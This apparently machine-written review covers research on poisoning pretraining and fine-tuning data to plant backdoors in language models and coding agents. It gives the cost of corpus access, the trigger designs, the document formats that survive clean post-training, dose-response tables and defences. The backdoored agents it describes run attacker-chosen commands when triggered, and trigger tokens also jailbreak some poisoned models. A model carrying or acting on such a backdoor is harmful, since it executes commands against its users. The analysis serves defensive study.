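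Someone who poisons a pretraining corpus needs to know much less about the learner than the 2012 attacker did. Part of this difference arises because the two attackers have different goals and because the 2012 paper deliberately studied a fully informed attacker.

All four attacks need access to the training data. The 2012 SVM attack had several other requirements, but for an outsider poisoning a pretraining corpus, getting this access is most of what the attacker has to do. A web page also goes through many more steps before it can affect a finished assistant than a training image does before it affects an SVM. Filters may delete the page, and post-training may remove what the model learned from it.

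### Getting poison into web-scale data

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can change the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues examined that assumption for ten large datasets gathered from the web in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). They assumed a relatively unskilled attacker with little money and no inside information, who knows only the published list of web addresses that a dataset's content comes from.

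They estimated that such an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images, for $60. That is about 40,000 images in the first and 75,000 in the second. During six months of monitoring, they counted more than 800 downloads of the ten datasets that an attacker could have poisoned.

To test whether this was enough to do harm, they simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model that matches images to text. With 1,000 poisoned images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the model misclassified a chosen image as the attacker wanted in 60% of cases. The simulated attacker could replace images but not their captions.

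Carlini and colleagues also searched two of the datasets for signs of earlier use of the method, and found none. They informed the maintainers of all ten, and six adopted a check that a downloaded file matches the original. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared still lacked such a check.

Later papers on language models, including Souly and colleagues' paper, cite this work as evidence that poisoning pretraining data is practical. It supports that claim only indirectly, because the $60 estimate is for image data. Carlini and colleagues also found that Wikipedia's regular snapshots, which many text corpora include, were vulnerable to a different attack. But *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reports that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open corpus.

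That 2026 paper has a more direct estimate for text, based on simulated comments on a sample of web pages:

- About 3.4% of the pages carried public comments.
- On those pages, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text.
- Of the pages that remained, 5.5% passed the filters used to build Dolma 3.

Multiplying these figures gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the corpus. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into it. The true number could be higher, because the simulation did not include websites' protections against automated posting. Other developers' filters may remove more or less than Dolma 3's.

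Whether poison survives also depends on its content. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In the same paper's tests, rewriting removed the poison from documents meant to make a model produce gibberish, but about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's opinions survived. Souly and colleagues put their gibberish documents straight into the training data, so their count of 250 applies to documents that have passed every filter.

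Souly and colleagues note that researchers have done less to study how feasible it is to poison fine-tuning data, which often comes from outside contractors. This gap matters for learned poison selection, which Muhamed and colleagues tested only in fine-tuning.

NIST is more cautious than Carlini and colleagues. It calls poisoning attacks difficult to mount in the real world because they require control over the training process, but it lists several documented cases. Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016, and at about the same time spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter. Someone also submitted altered samples of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that classifies malware, so that the service would misclassify the family.

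All three systems kept learning from material that outsiders sent them. Nothing in NIST's account suggests that the attackers knew the models' parameters. They could rely instead on knowing that the training pipeline would use their submissions.

### A backdoor that survives clean post-training

Hu and colleagues tested an attacker who does not know the model's architecture, tokenizer, clean data or training settings, or the finished agent's system prompt, tools or chat format. They assume only that the poisoned documents reach random positions in the pretraining corpus. As in their 250-document runs, the payload is a command the attacker chose.

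They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. Every model then went through three stages of clean post-training:

1. supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, many of them command-line tasks
2. training on about 9,400 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, to make the model safer
3. reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks with checkable answers

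The experiments compared a rare trigger with an ordinary one. The rare trigger was a string that does not occur in ordinary text, so the attacker has to place it where the agent will read it, for example on a web page. The ordinary trigger was a company's name inside a file path, which can appear in a user's own request.

They also compared two kinds of document. Some stated the association between trigger and payload in prose, as a technical note might. Others showed it in a mock conversation where the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the payload. The difference is like that between an encyclopedia entry that gives a town's former name and a conversation in which someone uses that name.

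The table gives results after the last stage of post-training, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds, with the range across seeds in brackets. The researchers sampled 32 answers to each prompt and counted the prompts for which at least one answer contained the payload.

| Trigger | Model size | Stated, at least once in 32 attempts | Stated, single attempt | Demonstrated, at least once in 32 attempts |
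|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% | 3.2% |
| Rare | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Rare | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Rare | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% | 0.0% |

Hu and colleagues defend the 32-attempt measure because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This is reasonable, but attempts on the same prompt are not independent. With the rare trigger, 4% of single attempts succeeded on one of the largest models. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, about 73% of prompts would have produced the payload within 32 attempts, but only 20% did. The successes cluster on certain prompts, so repeated attempts help an attacker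 less than you would expect from the single-attempt rate.

The gap between the two triggers is also hard to interpret. Tests of the rare trigger used unrelated command-line tasks and excluded any that might produce the payload without a trigger, such as requests to install something. Tests of the ordinary trigger used set-up requests, which are much closer to the excluded tasks. Some of the difference between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from the requests. A test with the same set-up requests but another company's name in the path would separate the effect of the trigger from that of the requests, but the controls used other kinds of task.

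The ordinary trigger generalized beyond the paths in the poisoned documents. After supervised fine-tuning, the largest model produced the payload on 92.0% of prompts with new paths and 92.2% of prompts with paths from its training data. The attacker therefore doesn't have to predict the exact path on the victim's machine.

### Stating an association and demonstrating it

Documents that stated the association worked at least as well as demonstrations in every comparison, and far better with the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach the model a pattern of response that clean conversations in post-training can easily overwrite. Statements may instead teach it something closer to a fact, which it can later use in formats absent from the poison.

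A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that the attacker does not know the chat format. The researchers wrote the demonstrations in 32 public chat formats and left out the one the finished agent would use, whereas prose does not depend on a chat format. Demonstrations in the correct format might have worked much better, as they do in fine-tuning attacks, but the experiment did not test this. The prose documents also varied more in style than the demonstrations, which may have helped them.

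Repeated training runs are marked "helpful" for pretraining attacks because the demonstrations failed. The recipe requires no computation on the victim's model, but Hu and colleagues had to train models to discover which kind of document works. An attacker without test runs might well have chosen the wrong kind. Later attackers have less need to repeat the comparison now that it is public.

The backdoor survived post-training and became more visible. Right after pretraining, the largest models produced the payload on an average of 30.2% of prompts with the ordinary trigger, ranging from 1.3% to 85.0% across three seeds. Supervised fine-tuning raised the average to 92.0%, and the last two stages left it almost unchanged. Hu and colleagues attribute the rise to the chat format, which the models had not learned before fine-tuning. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could have missed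 a backdoor that later worked on nearly every prompt.

Larger models were more vulnerable on average for every trigger and kind of document that had a measurable effect. But *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* found that, at a poison rate of 0.1%, pretrained models of all sizes shifted their preference between two entities towards the attacker's choice by about 19 to 21 percentage points. After clean fine-tuning, the remaining shift was 7.4 points in a model with 65 million parameters and 2.6 points in one with 1.3 billion.

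These experiments differ in payload, fine-tuning data and whether they involve a trigger, so they do not directly contradict each other. They do show that poison does not always last longer in larger models. The preference experiment also used questions paired with answers, which are closer to demonstrations than to statements. Comparing both kinds of document with the same payload would help explain why the results differ.

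### How much poison the agents needed

In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, a poison rate of 0.1% is 100 million tokens, or about 500,000 documents at the average length in these experiments. If outsiders' text survived at the 0.13% rate estimated for public comments, an attacker would have to try about 385 million pages to place that many documents. The 0.1% poison rate is also ten times the share of an image dataset that Carlini and colleagues estimated would cost $60 to poison.

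Hu and colleagues reduced the dose for the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare trigger, using one training run at each level.

| Poison rate | Poisoned tokens | At least once in 32 attempts | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 10 million | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 500,000 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The backdoor was still present at the lowest of these rates, since the agent never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger. But it was very weak, with a single-attempt success rate of 0.07%, or about 22 successes in 32,000 attempts. The higher result at the lower dose is probably noise, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge.

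These 500,000 tokens, spread over 2,500 documents, are slightly more than the 420,000 that were enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish payload to work before any post-training.

None of these low-dose runs used the ordinary trigger, which produced the 92.7% figure. In separate runs with that trigger and 2,500 documents, the finished agents with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters never issued the command. The 4-billion-parameter model was tested with only 250 documents, and that attack also failed. It is therefore unknown how far an attacker could reduce the dose and still get the paper's strongest result.

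### Are research backdoors realistic?

On the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that many research backdoors would never reach users. They think a backdoor is worth defending against only if the model keeps its capabilities and behaves reasonably without the trigger, because an ordinary audit would otherwise reject the model. In their view, the usual method, cheap supervised fine-tuning, often damages models too much to meet this standard.

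They trained a few hundred backdoored models, based on open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and compared them with models fine-tuned on clean data. On three common benchmarks of reasoning and general knowledge, the average difference was close to zero. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the changes in score ranged from −7.5 to +10 points. Most models also showed no sign of the payload when a single-token trigger was absent. These results only weakly support the claim that poisoning ruins a model's capabilities.

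Hughes and colleagues have stronger evidence on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. They added thousands of different tokens to harmful requests, and many besides the planted trigger made the poisoned models comply. In Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked only around the middle of the list. Because so many tokens work, a routine safety test would probably catch such a model.

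Souly and colleagues found their fine-tuned backdoor to be precise, but this does not answer the objection. They tested the backdoor with the trigger missing and with a similar phrase, and neither test would show whether thousands of unrelated tokens also activate it.

Hu and colleagues partly answered the question of what an attacker must know about the training pipeline by poisoning pretraining and leaving post-training clean. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean model. After post-training, the models poisoned with prose documents chose the right first word of a command 67.2% of the time, against 64.6% for the clean model. They matched the whole command 11.5% of the time, against 11.9%. On prompts without the trigger, the post-trained agents produced the payload in at most 0.06% of attempts.

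An audit based on these measures would not have found the backdoor, but it would have been an undemanding audit. All the models were small by current standards, and they scored little better than chance on one of the five benchmarks. Hu and colleagues measured capability and the payload but did not test whether the poisoned agents had become easier to jailbreak, which is where Hughes and colleagues found the clearest damage.

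The amount of poison is a better reason to doubt that the attack is realistic. The agents with strong backdoors and normal capabilities had trained on half a million poisoned documents, and the backdoor almost disappeared with 2,500. Production models also go through much more post-training, and many have an extra stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which they train mainly on high-quality text. Hu and colleagues say it is unknown how this stage affects the poison.

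### What follows for threat models

A threat model describes the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge. NIST's 2025 taxonomy classifies knowledge using the white-box, grey-box and black-box categories introduced earlier, and cites the FAIL framework of Suciu and colleagues for the cases in between.

These categories come from the part of the taxonomy that covers classifiers and other predictive models. They fit the SVM attacks well but are less informative for the other two. The black-box label groups someone who can query a finished model with someone who poisons a corpus before the model exists. Learned poison selection would count as grey-box, but that label does not cover the hundreds of training runs the attack needs, which are the hardest requirement to meet.

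For generative models, NIST sorts attacks first by the attacker's objective and capabilities, such as control over training data, and then by the learning stage and the attacker's knowledge. This order suits pretraining poisoning better, because the outcome depends mostly on the attacker's access to the corpus and on the training that follows.

White-box analysis is still useful for studying the worst case, which is the main reason NIST gives for it. A defence that withstands the best attack possible with full knowledge also withstands attackers who know less. But experiments give only a lower bound on the worst-case damage, and the robustness proof for SVMs does not extend to large language models.

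NIST's definition of a white-box attack includes attackers who know which defences the developer uses. A white-box test of a pretraining attack on a language model would therefore also have to give the attacker the filters, the chat format and the post-training data. The attacker in Hu and colleagues' experiments had none of these, so their results are not a worst case at the poison rates they tested. An attacker who knew the post-training data might write documents whose effects survive post-training better.

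Keeping the model secret gives little protection against simple trigger poisoning. Hu and colleagues' attacker did not know the architecture, the tokenizer or the parameters, and the attack still succeeded at the highest dose. Secrecy protects better against an optimized attack that uses only a few examples, because the poison sets that Muhamed and colleagues selected transferred poorly to other models. But that protection disappears if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service.

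Keeping the data secret may give more protection. Carlini and colleagues' attacker relied on published lists of web addresses. Developers of open models also publish their filters, which an attacker can use to test whether poisoned text will pass. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* raises this concern but leaves open how much an attacker would gain. However, publication also lets outsiders look for poison, and an attacker who targets widely used websites does not need an exact list. Checking where text comes from is a more reliable defence than hiding the list. The same paper suggests giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, or separating comments from the main text before filtering.

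Full access to a finished model does not make a backdoor easy to find. Hughes and colleagues assumed a defender who has the model's parameters and knows the payload but does not have the training data. Two gradient-based search methods found other jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A third, which also used second derivatives, recovered it 42% of the time. These were simple backdoors, and a defender would not normally know the payload.

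Hu and colleagues conclude that agent developers cannot assume that pretraining data is clean and should check each command before the agent runs it. They suggest restricting the agent's permissions, running it in an isolated environment and asking a person to confirm risky actions. These measures work even if the developer doesn't know the trigger, but they don't protect against payloads that are only text, such as a false claim or a biased recommendation.
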